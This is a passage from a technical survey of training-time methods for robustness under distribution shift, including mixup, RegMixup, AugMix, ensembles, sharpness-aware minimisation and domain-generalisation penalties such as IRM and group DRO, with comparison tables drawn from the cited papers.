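Altering the inputs that a network trains on can also make it more robust, and this needs neither a new architecture nor extra computation at inference. Ordinary training treats the n training examples as if no other inputs existed. Vicinal risk minimisation, an idea from 2000, spreads each example over a region around it. It draws an altered pair (x̃ᵢ, ỹᵢ) from a chosen distribution around example i and minimises the expected loss

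(1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(f(x̃ᵢ), ỹᵢ)].

Calculating this expectation exactly is usually impractical, so training uses one new randomly altered copy of an example each time the example appears. If the alteration is random noise and the label stays the same, the network learns to tolerate small amounts of noise. Random crops and flips work the same way. Choosing an alteration means assuming which changes preserve the label, and the benefit under distribution shift depends on how well that assumption fits the shift.

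### Mixup

Mixup, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, blends two training examples i and j, including their labels:

x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ
ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Each label is a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution. A small α gives values of λ near 0 or 1, so one picture dominates, while a large α gives values near 0.5.

Suppose mixup blends a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, giving the cat picture a weight λ of 0.7. A pixel with brightness 0.9 in the cat picture and 0.4 in the dog picture becomes 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75, and the label becomes 70% cat and 30% dog. The loss is −0.7 log p_cat − 0.3 log p_dog. It is lowest, at 0.61, when the network outputs 70% cat and 30% dog, and rises to 1.39 when the network outputs 99% and 1%, so mixup penalises overconfidence on blended pictures.

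Mixup also makes networks less confident on ordinary pictures. Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *RegMixup* that the mixing weight λ is almost never exactly 0 or 1, so the network almost never trains on a clean picture with its full label, and it learns to predict softened labels for everything. They trained a WideResNet-28-10, a wide convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with and without mixup. They then blended 1,000 pairs of pictures from different classes in 20 proportions and measured the entropy of the predictions, which is high when the probability is spread over several classes. The entropy was low at every proportion with ordinary training but high at almost every proportion with mixup.

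Detection gets worse when a network's uncertainty on familiar inputs rises towards its level on unfamiliar ones. High uncertainty alone would not hurt detection, because a detector only compares inputs with one another. Mixup raised the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 76.6% to 81.7%, but lowered its AUROC for detecting SVHN's house numbers as out-of-distribution from 0.960 to 0.875.

Underconfidence does not seem to fully explain why mixup makes out-of-distribution detection worse. Pinto and colleagues fitted temperatures on held-out data. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with mixup needed a temperature of 0.73, which raises confidence, while the ordinary network needed 1.32, which lowers it. On CIFAR-100, the mixup network needed 1.09, so it was still slightly overconfident, yet mixup made detection worse there too.

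### RegMixup

RegMixup keeps the ordinary loss on the clean example and adds the mixup loss as a regulariser:

loss = CE(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + η · CE(f(x̃), ỹ),

where CE is the usual classification loss and η sets the strength of the regulariser. Pinto and colleagues use η = 1.

The clean examples teach the network to be confident on ordinary pictures, so the blends can be much stronger. With plain mixup, a ResNet-50's validation accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.1% at α = 0.1 to 71.5% at α = 20. With RegMixup, the best values of α were 10 and 20. At α = 20, about 95% of the blends have λ between 0.35 and 0.65. These nearly even blends don't resemble anything in the training set, and the network learns to split its probability between two classes on them. In the blending experiment, uncertainty was low near the clean pictures and high in between, which is the pattern a detector needs.

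RegMixup processes two images per example instead of one, so it should double the arithmetic of training. Pinto and colleagues measured almost 1.5× the training time of an ordinary network, compared with about 1.2× for mixup. The time probably didn't double because the ordinary network left part of the processor idle or spent time loading data.

### RegMixup compared with an ensemble of five

Pinto and colleagues compared RegMixup with a deep ensemble of five networks, averaging results over five random seeds. The CIFAR rows in the table are for the WideResNet and the ImageNet rows for a ResNet-50. CIFAR-10.2 is a second remake of the CIFAR-10 test set, after CIFAR-10.1. AugMix augments images by applying random chains of edits.

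| | Ordinary | Mixup | RegMixup | AugMix | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 1× | 1.2× | 1.5× | 4× | 5× |
| Inference compute | 1× | 1× | 1× | 1× | 5× |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 97.0% | 97.5% | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 76.6% | 81.7% | 83.1% | 90.0% | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 90.7% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 84.8% | 86.6% | 88.1% | 85.9% | 85.6% |
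| CIFAR-100 | 81.6% | 82.6% | 83.3% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 52.5% | 57.0% | 59.4% | 68.2% | 55.6% |
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 77.2% | 77.7% | 76.9% | 78.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 64.5% | 64.6% | 65.7% | 64.9% | 66.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 36.4% | 39.1% | 39.8% | 38.3% | 38.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.7% | 26.3% | 27.0% | 25.6% | 27.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.8% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 2.6% | 2.1% |

RegMixup beat the ensemble on all four shifted CIFAR sets, and again when Pinto and colleagues repeated the CIFAR experiments with a ResNet-50. On ImageNet, the ensemble was more accurate on ordinary photographs and on ImageNet-V2, the shifted set closest to them. RegMixup was more accurate on ImageNet-R, and the two were level on sketches. RegMixup also led on ImageNet-A, but this is weaker evidence of robustness because that set consists of pictures a ResNet-50 misclassified. Averaging five ResNet-50s brings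 the prediction closer to the mistake such networks typically make, which may be why the ensemble did worse there than a single network.

SNGP and DUQ, the single-network methods that track distance from the training data, improved accuracy less. SNGP scored 78.4% on CIFAR-10-C, about the same as the ensemble, and 57.2% on CIFAR-100-C. DUQ scored 71.6% on CIFAR-10-C, a figure Pinto and colleagues took from an earlier paper because DUQ's training was unstable in their own experiments on CIFAR-100.

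Detection favoured the ensemble. The next table gives AUROC, with the WideResNet in the CIFAR rows. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training set, OOD set | Ordinary | Mixup | RegMixup | SNGP | AugMix | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.886 | 0.832 | 0.896 | 0.906 | 0.898 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.960 | 0.875 | 0.967 | 0.953 | 0.913 | 0.975 |
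| CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.902 | 0.900 | 0.890 | 0.895 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.813 | 0.791 | 0.811 | 0.833 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.797 | 0.787 | 0.893 | 0.868 | 0.766 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | 0.810 | 0.806 | 0.831 | 0.826 | 0.806 | 0.834 |
| ImageNet, ImageNet-O | 0.560 | 0.555 | 0.571 | not tested | 0.569 | 0.533 |

The ensemble scored higher than RegMixup in eight of 13 detection tests, counting the ResNet-50 results on CIFAR, although Pinto and colleagues write that RegMixup outperforms the ensemble in most cases. The ensemble's advantage was most consistent when the unfamiliar pictures resembled the familiar ones. It led by 0.016 to 0.025 in all four tests that separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. RegMixup's clearest win was on SVHN after training on CIFAR-100. Every method was close to chance on ImageNet-O.

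RegMixup's strongest results are on calibration, although they appear only in the paper's appendix. The paper uses a version of expected calibration error (ECE) whose confidence bins adapt to the distribution of predictions. After temperature scaling, RegMixup had a lower calibration error than the ensemble in all 17 comparisons, 12 of them under distribution shift. On CIFAR-100-C, the WideResNet trained with RegMixup scored 0.079, compared with 0.124 for the ensemble. Many of the other differences were tiny, such as 0.0257 against 0.0260 on CIFAR-10.1. Without temperature scaling, RegMixup had the lower error in every comparison except ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Mixup and AugMix were both better calibrated than RegMixup on CIFAR-10-C.

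### How fair the comparison is

Pinto and colleagues chose the ImageNet hyperparameters on a tenth of the test set. This is unusual but probably matters little, because they left those images out of the evaluation and every method could be tuned on them. For CIFAR, they used a tenth of the training set instead.

Tuning can add more to RegMixup's computational cost than the longer training does. The hyperparameter search on CIFAR covered 33 settings, combining 11 values of α with three of η. Each setting takes 1.5 times as much training as an ordinary network, so the full search takes as much as about 50 ordinary networks, far more than an ensemble of five. The search may not be necessary, though. With η = 1 and α anywhere from 5 to 30, the WideResNet's validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 97.1% and 97.3%, so a user could use α = 10 or 20 without searching.

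The ensemble was also at a disadvantage because its members were trained without mixup. The experiment compares one strongly regularised network with five that use only weak regularisers, such as crops, flips and weight decay. It shows that adding RegMixup to a network can help more than adding four ordinary networks, but not how much those four would add if they also used RegMixup. Training five RegMixup networks would take 7.5× as long as training one ordinary network. Training three would take 4.5× as long, which is about the same as training five ordinary networks, and the ensemble would use less computation per query. Pinto and colleagues tested neither of these RegMixup ensembles.

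Their calibration results may also understate how well calibrated a deep ensemble is. They averaged the members' raw scores before applying the temperature, whereas a standard deep ensemble averages probabilities. If one member of a two-class ensemble gives a class 99% and another gives it 50%, averaging the probabilities gives about 75%, but averaging the raw scores gives 91%. Averaging raw scores therefore lowers confidence less when members disagree, and they disagree more under shift.

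The paper gives no error bars, so differences of a few tenths of a point, or a few thousandths in AUROC, are weak evidence. The 4 to 5 point gaps on the corrupted CIFAR sets are much larger.

### AugMix, PixMix and the test's own corruptions

Unlike mixup, AugMix alters one picture at a time and keeps its label. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and Stickland and Murray (2020), in *Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration*, set out its steps:

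1. Build three chains, each with one to three randomly chosen operations, such as a rotation by 2° or 15°.
2. Apply each chain to the original picture x, and average the three results with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1. This gives x_aug = Σₖ wₖ chainₖ(x).
3. Blend the result with the original, x̃ = (1 − m)x + m·x_aug, with a random m between 0 and 1.
4. Train on x̃ with the original label.

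The full method also uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to penalise differences between the network's predictions for several versions of the same picture. This doubles or triples the number of pictures in each training step, and is the main reason AugMix takes almost 4× as long to train.

PixMix, from 2022, blends training pictures with structurally complex images, such as fractals, that belong to none of the classes. Over a few random rounds, it combines the current picture with a fractal or an altered copy of the original, by addition or multiplication. The label stays the same. PixMix has no consistency penalty, so each training step processes only one version of each picture.

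AugMix's 90.0% on CIFAR-10-C is far above every other score in Pinto and colleagues' comparison, but its lead disappears on new photographs. The difference is easiest to see as the share of an ordinary network's errors that each method removes:

| Test set | RegMixup | AugMix | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (artificial corruptions) | 28% | 57% | 7% |
| CIFAR-10.1 (new photographs) | 22% | 9% | 16% |
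| CIFAR-10.2 (new photographs) | 21% | 7% | 5% |

RegMixup removed a similar share of errors on all three sets, while AugMix removed over half on the corrupted images and less than a tenth on the other two. On ImageNet, RegMixup also outperformed AugMix on all four natural shifts.

AugMix leaves out the operations that produce the corrupted test sets, so it does not train the network directly on the test's own corruptions. But Pinto and colleagues suspect that its edits still resemble artificial corruptions closely enough to improve robustness to them in particular. This fits Taori and colleagues' finding that robustness to synthetic shifts often does not carry over to natural ones.

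CutMix pastes a patch of one picture into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the areas. It shows the opposite pattern. In a smaller experiment by Pinto and colleagues, it lowered the WideResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 76.6% to 71.4% but raised it on CIFAR-10.2 from 84.8% to 87.1%. Whether an augmentation raises or lowers accuracy on corrupted pictures is therefore a poor guide to whether it helps with new photographs.

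### Combining augmentation with ensembles

Augmentation and ensembling both improve accuracy, but combining them can worsen calibration. In *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) added mixup to three kinds of ensemble: deep ensembles of four, BatchEnsembles of four and Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mixup made all three more accurate but worse calibrated.

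They explain that mixup and ensembling both correct overconfidence. Suppose an ordinary network is right 90% of the time but reports 94% confidence on average. Averaging the predictions of several such networks might lower the confidence to 91%, which improves calibration. If mixup has already lowered each network's confidence to 89%, averaging might lower it further to 86% while raising accuracy, which leaves the ensemble underconfident. Label smoothing caused the same problem, especially when the smoothing was strong.

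Wen and colleagues' remedy, CAMixup, applies mixup only to classes on which the network is overconfident:

1. After each pass over the training data, measure the accuracy and the average confidence for every class on validation data.
2. In the next pass, use mixup for a class if its accuracy is no higher than its confidence.
3. Train on ordinary pictures for the other classes.

On CIFAR-10, CAMixup used mixup for cats and dogs in over 80% of passes, and for cars and ships in under 10%. It reduced the BatchEnsemble's expected calibration error (ECE) more than fivefold compared with plain mixup, and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The effects were smaller on ImageNet. A BatchEnsemble of ResNet-50s had 77.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.020 without mixup, 77.5% and 0.021 with mixup, and 77.4% and 0.015 with CAMixup.

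These results are for in-distribution data. Networks tend to become overconfident as a shift gets stronger, so the lower confidence that mixup produces may do less harm on shifted data, or even help. Wen and colleagues also found that mixup made ensembles more accurate on corrupted images.

A simpler remedy is to apply temperature scaling after averaging the members' predictions. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (2021) reports that this order can halve an ensemble's expected calibration error (ECE) when training data are scarce. Scaling each member separately doesn't have the same effect, because averaging then lowers the confidence again. *Subnetwork ensembling and data augmentation*, which studies several small members inside one network, nevertheless describes the literature on combining ensembling with data augmentation as inconsistent.

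Part of the inconsistency may come from the kind of augmentation. AugMix does not soften labels, so by Wen and colleagues' reasoning it should combine well with ensembles. Stickland and Murray's results are consistent with this. They used AugMix, without its consistency penalty, to train a ResNeXt-29, another convolutional network, both alone and as a BatchEnsemble of four. On CIFAR-10, the BatchEnsemble had a lower error than the single network (3.4% versus 4.0%) and the same ECE (0.012). On CIFAR-100, it had both a lower error (17.7% versus 21.0%) and a lower ECE (0.050 versus 0.074).

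On corrupted pictures, almost all the improvement came from augmentation:

| Method | Error, CIFAR-10-C | ECE | Error, CIFAR-100-C | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 26.5% | 0.135 | 50.1% | 0.199 |
| BatchEnsemble | 27.0% | 0.132 | 50.8% | 0.199 |
| BatchEnsemble with AugMix | 11.5% | 0.048 | 34.0% | 0.099 |

Training the BatchEnsemble took about five times as much arithmetic as training the single network, because each image went through all four members and training lasted 250 passes instead of 200. Without AugMix, this extra computation did not improve accuracy on corrupted images. However, the members of a BatchEnsemble tend to make nearly the same predictions, which limits the benefit of combining them, so this result is weak evidence about ensembles of separately trained networks.

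Stickland and Murray also gave each ensemble member a different strength of augmentation, to make the members less alike. This slightly improved calibration on corrupted images. With one version of AugMix, ECE on CIFAR-100-C fell from 0.107 to 0.102, but accuracy did not clearly change.

### Detection across 56 training recipes

The detection results so far come from a few networks, each with one or two detectors. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on each of 56 existing ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet. None of the detectors needs retraining or examples of OOD data. The eight OOD datasets ranged from classes similar to ImageNet's to handwritten digits and artificial patterns.

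More accurate classifiers were also better detectors only up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, about 76%. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it, so beyond 76%, more accurate classifiers were slightly worse detectors on average.

The table gives the average AUROC over all detectors and OOD sets. TorchVision 2 is a modern recipe that combines mixup, CutMix, label smoothing, stronger augmentation and a moving average of the weights.

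| Recipe | ImageNet accuracy | ECE | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.9% | 0.035 | 0.889 |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 0.019 | 0.897 |
| PixMix, 90 passes | 77.4% | 0.015 | 0.881 |
| RegMixup | 76.7% | 0.029 | 0.881 |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 0.204 | 0.841 |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 0.188 | 0.797 |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 0.413 | 0.743 |

RegMixup avoided most of the damage that mixup does to detection, but it did no better than ordinary training. This is less favourable than Pinto and colleagues' results on CIFAR, and roughly in line with their small gain on ImageNet-O. AugMix and PixMix also barely changed detection, but they improved accuracy and calibration. All these results are averages over detectors and datasets, with a spread of about 0.1, so differences of 0.01 mean little.

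The mixup network's ECE of 0.204 is much higher than the 0.023 that Pinto and colleagues measured for their mixup network, using a similar measure before temperature scaling. They used very weak mixing for ImageNet (α = 0.1), so the strength of mixing and other training settings probably explain much of the difference.

Krumpl and colleagues also found that mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2 made the networks' internal features progressively more compressed, and that the highest raw scores for familiar and unfamiliar pictures overlapped more. This may explain why mixup hurt detection on CIFAR-100 even though the network there was not underconfident.

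The damage depended heavily on the detector. Krumpl and colleagues tested ReAct, which clips unusually strong activations, with its threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet pictures. It wrongly accepted 17% of photographs of unfamiliar plants with the original network, 40% with mixup, 59% with CutMix and 89% with TorchVision 2. Detectors that measure distances between features, or correlations among them, were much more stable. In an analysis of variance, the interaction between recipe and detector explained 21% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 10% for the recipe alone and 7% for the detector alone.

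Someone who wants the accuracy of a modern recipe can therefore recover part of the loss by changing the detector, which requires no retraining. The study did not include deep ensembles, so it doesn't show whether averaging several such networks would help more. A small check with four vision transformers gave similar results.

### Generated images and augmentation fitted to the shift

Generative models are a more elaborate way to add training inputs. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, trained four kinds of generator from scratch on six image datasets, then added the generated images to the training sets of four kinds of classifier. They trained each generator only on the classifier's own training data, so any gain came from the generated images rather than from other datasets.

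In Kua and Song's experiments, training classifiers on generated pictures sometimes raised in-distribution (ID) accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Generators tended to help less when the classifiers could more easily distinguish their pictures from real ones. Where the gains were largest, ordinary augmentation achieved most of them with the same number of training steps and without a generator. Training a generator took 9 million image updates on most of the datasets, equal to 180 passes over CIFAR-10, and some generators needed hundreds of steps to produce each picture. Kua and Song did not measure accuracy under shift, where generated pictures might still be more useful, but their results give no computational reason to prefer them.

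Another approach is to fit the augmentation to the expected shift. For tumour slides, one can vary the colours of the two standard stains, because hospitals stain differently. For wildlife cameras, one can cut out the animals and paste them onto other backgrounds. Both methods require knowledge of the data, and the second also needs the outline of each animal. In *D-GAP*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the gains from generic augmentations such as CutMix as inconsistent under real-world shifts, and try to automate the fitting.

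D-GAP mixes each labelled picture x₁ with an unlabelled picture x₂ from the new domain. It first applies a Fourier transform, which writes a picture as a sum of waves. Each wave has an amplitude A, which carries much of the style, and a phase, which carries much of the layout. The method then replaces the amplitude at each frequency with

A_mix = (1 − D)·A(x₁) + D·A(x₂)

and keeps the phase of x₁. The weight D is larger at frequencies where a change in amplitude would affect the network's loss more, so the mixing is strongest where the network depends most on the style of its training domain. Finally, D-GAP blends in some of the two original pictures to restore fine detail. Finding D requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the input's amplitudes, which adds computation in training but none at inference.

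Compared with other generic methods, D-GAP raised OOD accuracy by 4.2 points on Camelyon17's tumour slides and by 9.3 points on galaxy images from a different telescope. It also raised the F1 score, which gives rare classes more weight, by 2.1 points on wildlife photographs and 5.6 points on bird calls. These gains are not directly comparable with those of RegMixup and ordinary ensembles because D-GAP, unlike them, needs unlabelled inputs from the new domain before training.

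## Penalties on weights, sharpness and differences between training domains

Many regularisers change the loss or the length of training rather than the training inputs. Most add little computation to a training run, and none changes the computation needed for inference. Some need information that ordinary training doesn't, such as which domain or group each example came from.

### Weight decay, label smoothing and early stopping

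Weight decay penalises large weights, with a strength set by λ. With K classes and strength ε, label smoothing changes the true class's target from 1 to 1 − ε + ε/K and every other class's target from 0 to ε/K. With ε = 0.1 and ten classes, the targets are 0.91 and 0.01, so the loss rises if the network becomes more than 91% confident in the true class. Early stopping ends training before the network fits the training set perfectly. Weight decay and label smoothing add almost no computation, and early stopping reduces it.

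On many shifts, these regularisers improve OOD accuracy only as much as they improve ID accuracy, as Miller and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. Early stopping can improve OOD accuracy more where the two accuracies conflict, as in the experiments of Teney and colleagues, but the right time to stop could not be chosen using ID validation data.

Strong regularisation can reduce accuracy on rare groups when the training data contain a spurious correlation. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Most birds appear on the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. An ordinary ResNet-50 was 97.3% accurate on average but 60.0% accurate on its worst group. Increasing the weight penalty λ from 0.0001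 to 1 reduced worst-group accuracy to 21.3%, and stopping training early instead reduced it to 6.7%, while average accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases. When a network can't fit every example, it can minimise average loss by fitting the common examples at the expense of the rare ones.

There is less evidence on label smoothing. Apart from Wen and colleagues' results on underconfident ensembles, it comes mostly from training recipes such as TorchVision 2. These recipes combine label smoothing with mixup and CutMix, so the effect of label smoothing alone on detection is unclear.

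### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, define its objective as

min_w max_{‖ε‖ ≤ ρ} L(w + ε),

plus ordinary weight decay, where ε is a change to the weights and ρ is the radius of the neighbourhood. Near a minimum with curvature a, the loss rises by aρ²/2 at distance ρ. With ρ = 0.05, that is 0.125 for a sharp minimum with a = 100, and 0.00125 for a flat one with a = 1. Each training step works as follows:

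1. Compute the gradient g of the batch's loss at the current weights w.
2. Move to w + ρg/‖g‖, which is roughly the worst point in the neighbourhood.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Go back to w and take an ordinary step with the new gradient.

Each of SAM's two gradients needs a forward and a backward pass, so a step takes 6F per input instead of 3F. To make the comparison fair in their ID tests, Foret and colleagues also ran ordinary training for twice as many epochs and used the better of its two results. SAM still reduced the error of a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 from 18.8% to 16.5%. They tuned ρ over six values, which takes as much computation as twelve ordinary runs, but found 0.05 was a good default.

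Several variants reduce the extra computation or the training time. LookSAM computes the additional gradient only at some steps. Computing it at every fifth step would bring total computation down to about 1.2× that of standard training. ESAM perturbs only some of the weights and uses part of each batch. *SAMPa* (2024) computes the two gradients in parallel, which shortens training time but doesn't reduce total computation.

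*DGSAM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adapts SAM to training data from several domains. With S domains, ordinary training (ERM) computes S gradients per step, one for each domain, and SAM computes 2S. DGSAM computes S + 1, because it moves uphill along one domain's gradient after another and reuses those gradients for the final update. With three training domains, SAM took about twice as long per step as ERM, and DGSAM about 1.5 times as long.

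The table shows OOD accuracy on DomainBed. The average covers its five datasets of real images, which include OfficeHome (everyday objects in four styles) and TerraIncognita (wildlife photos from cameras at different sites).

| Method | Training time | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1× | 67.0% | 47.0% | 63.8% |
| SAM | 2× | 69.6% | 43.3% | 64.5% |
| DGSAM | 1.5× | 70.8% | 49.9% | 67.2% |
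| SWAD (averages weights along one run) | about 1× | 70.6% | 50.0% | 66.9% |

SAM's average gain over ERM was small, and it lost 3.7 points on the wildlife images. SWAD gained much more with hardly any extra computation. Song and colleagues ran only DGSAM and took the other scores from earlier papers, so differences in tuning may explain part of DGSAM's lead. They did not report calibration or detection.

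### Whether flat minima cause robustness

The main argument for flatness is that a change in the data can have the same effect as a change in the weights. In a linear model, for instance, multiplying every input by 1.1 is equivalent to multiplying every weight by 1.1. If the loss is flat around the trained weights, a shift equivalent to a small change in them should barely raise the loss. But many shifts are not equivalent to a small change. Reversing a spurious correlation, for example, is equivalent to flipping the sign of the weights on the spurious feature. Foret and colleagues also prove a bound that links flatness to test loss, but only for new data from the training distribution.

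Song and colleagues accept the argument but think SAM measures the wrong kind of flatness. Suppose a small change in the weights raises the loss by 1 in one domain and lowers it by 1 in another. The average loss stays the same, so SAM treats the point as flat, although neither domain's loss is flat there. Song and colleagues call such points fake flat minima. On DomainNet, the largest of the five datasets, replacing SAM with DGSAM reduced sharpness on an unseen domain from 70.6 to 42.5 but raised average accuracy only from 44.3% to 45.5%.

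*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest evidence against flatness. The usual definition of sharpness is flawed because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 can change the sharpness without changing any prediction. The paper therefore uses adaptive sharpness, which scales the allowed change in each weight by the weight's size. In one experiment, each weight could change by at most 0.2%.

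Across 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet with different amounts of weight decay, dropout and augmentation, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative, both on ImageNet and on shifted versions of it. Sharper minima consistently had lower OOD error in several of the experiments, which also covered fine-tuned CLIP models. Sharpness mostly reflected training settings such as the learning rate.

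These correlations are between networks trained in different ways, so they don't rule out that reducing sharpness helps when everything else stays the same, but they do make flatness a poor way to choose between trained networks. *In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (2024) also found that the OOD accuracy of interpolated CLIP models could be predicted from the sharpness of individual layers but not from overall sharpness. SAM may therefore improve accuracy for reasons other than overall flatness.

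### Four ways to use domain or group labels

Training data often come from several known domains, such as different hospitals or wildlife cameras. Four well-known methods use the domain labels. Below, L_d is the average loss on training domain d.

- CORAL (2016) penalises differences between domains in the mean μ and covariance C of the features. For domains A and B, it adds λ(‖μ_A − μ_B‖² + ‖C_A − C_B‖²) to the loss.
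- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM, 2019) looks for features on which the same output layer is optimal in every domain. The practical version multiplies the raw scores by a number s and adds λ(dL_d/ds)² at s = 1 for each domain. This is zero if no domain would benefit from higher or lower confidence.
- V-REx (2020) adds β times the variance of the losses L_d across domains.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest loss of any group instead of the average. The groups can be domains, or combinations such as "waterbird on land".

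V-REx, CORAL and group DRO each add little computation. V-REx uses only the losses that training already computes. For a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, CORAL's covariance takes about 4 million multiplications per image, compared with about 4 billion operations for the forward pass. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO increased training time by less than 5%.

Suppose that a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds using photographs from two places, A and B. Both kinds of bird are equally common. The bird's shape points to the right answer 80% of the time in both places. The background does so 95% of the time in A and 85% in B, but only 10% of the time in a third place, where the network will be used. Compare a network that looks only at the background, with 90% confidence, and one that looks only at shape, with 80% confidence:

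| | Background | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in A, in B and in the new place | 95%, 85%, 10% | 80%, 80%, 80% |
| Average training loss (ERM) | 0.325 | 0.500 |
| Difference in feature mean and variance (CORAL) | 0 | 0 |
| Average squared derivative (IRM) | 0.012 | 0 |
| Variance of the losses (V-REx) | 0.012 | 0 |
| Largest loss, with places as groups (group DRO) | 0.435 | 0.500 |
| Largest loss, with bird and background as groups (group DRO) | 2.303 | 0.500 |

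ERM selects the background network. CORAL does too, because half of the pictures in each place show water and its penalty ignores the labels. The penalty would increase if one place had more water or brighter pictures. IRM and V-REx penalise the background network, but the shape network has the lower total only when λ or β is above about 14.5. Group DRO also selects the background network if the groups are places, since that network does better than the shape network even in B. It selects the shape network only if someone has labelled the backgrounds, because waterbirds on land then form their own group, and the background network is confidently wrong about all of them.

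Experiments with coloured digits show similar differences. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025), the worst-case risk after the colours changed was about 0.95 for ERM, 0.90 for group DRO and 0.65 for IRM. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) notes that CORAL fails to identify this kind of shift.

### How ERM compares on DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned ERM as carefully as its competitors and found that no method beat its average accuracy by more than one percentage point, however they chose the hyperparameters. The oracle rows use validation data from the hidden test domain.

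| Data and selection method | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven datasets, held-back training examples | 67.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 65.5% |
| Seven datasets, cross-validation | 63.8% | 63.9% | 62.9% | 61.8% |
| Seven datasets, oracle | 68.9% | 69.1% | 69.2% | 68.4% |
| Coloured digits only, held-back training examples | 52.0% | 51.7% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
| Coloured digits only, oracle | 58.5% | 57.6% | 70.2% | 61.2% |

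The last two rows show why IRM is hard to use. It did much better than ERM on the coloured digits, but only with settings chosen on the test domain. Networks that use colour score well on validation data from the training domains, so choosing settings with that data tends to select those under which the penalty fails. V-REx was not in the first edition of DomainBed. In the scores that Song and colleagues collected for the five real datasets, it averaged 61.9%, below ERM's 63.8%.

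Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's strength mainly to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning. They do not rule out that other methods can beat it, and many later papers report that theirs do. One recurring problem in these papers is how they choose hyperparameters. For example, *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* reports that methods that align gradients across domains beat ERM on the real datasets, but it selected hyperparameters on the test domain.

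The other problem is weak baselines. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) reran ERM and IB-ERM, which penalises features that carry too much information, on TerraIncognita. The published scores were 46.1% for ERM and 56.4% for IB-ERM, a gap of about 10 points. The rerun gave 49.0% and 50.3%, a gap of 1.3 points. ERM's average on the five real datasets has also risen. *High-Rate Mixout* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) measured 67.8% for ERM and 67.3% for CORAL. That ERM score is higher than DGSAM's in Song and colleagues' comparison.

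*Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) concludes that OOD generalisation remains unsolved even with large pretrained models, citing work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues on contaminated test sets.

A separate objection is that average accuracy is the wrong target. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives the example of one model with an error of 0.3 in every domain and another with an error of 0 in half of the domains and 0.5 in the rest. ERM picks the second model because its average error is lower, at 0.25, even though its worst-case error is higher.

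Most of the methods fail on that measure too when a correlation reverses. In one such test, from *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), ERM, CORAL, IRM, V-REx and group DRO all scored between 20% and 22%, while the paper's own method reached 59.9%.

*Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) still describes ERM's success as a puzzle. Its theory favours using domain information to adapt the prediction to the domain at inference, rather than to look for features that work in every domain. As of 2026, penalties on differences between domains do not reliably beat well-tuned ERM in average accuracy on DomainBed.

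### Group DRO needs strong regularisation

Group DRO has clearer successes when the groups are labelled and the goal is worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues found that large networks usually need strong regularisation as well. They tested it on three datasets: Waterbirds, hair colour in CelebA, and MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence contradicts another. In MultiNLI, words such as "never" are a spurious sign of contradiction. Group DRO keeps a weight q_g for each group g and repeats three steps:

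1. Draw examples from a group and compute their loss.
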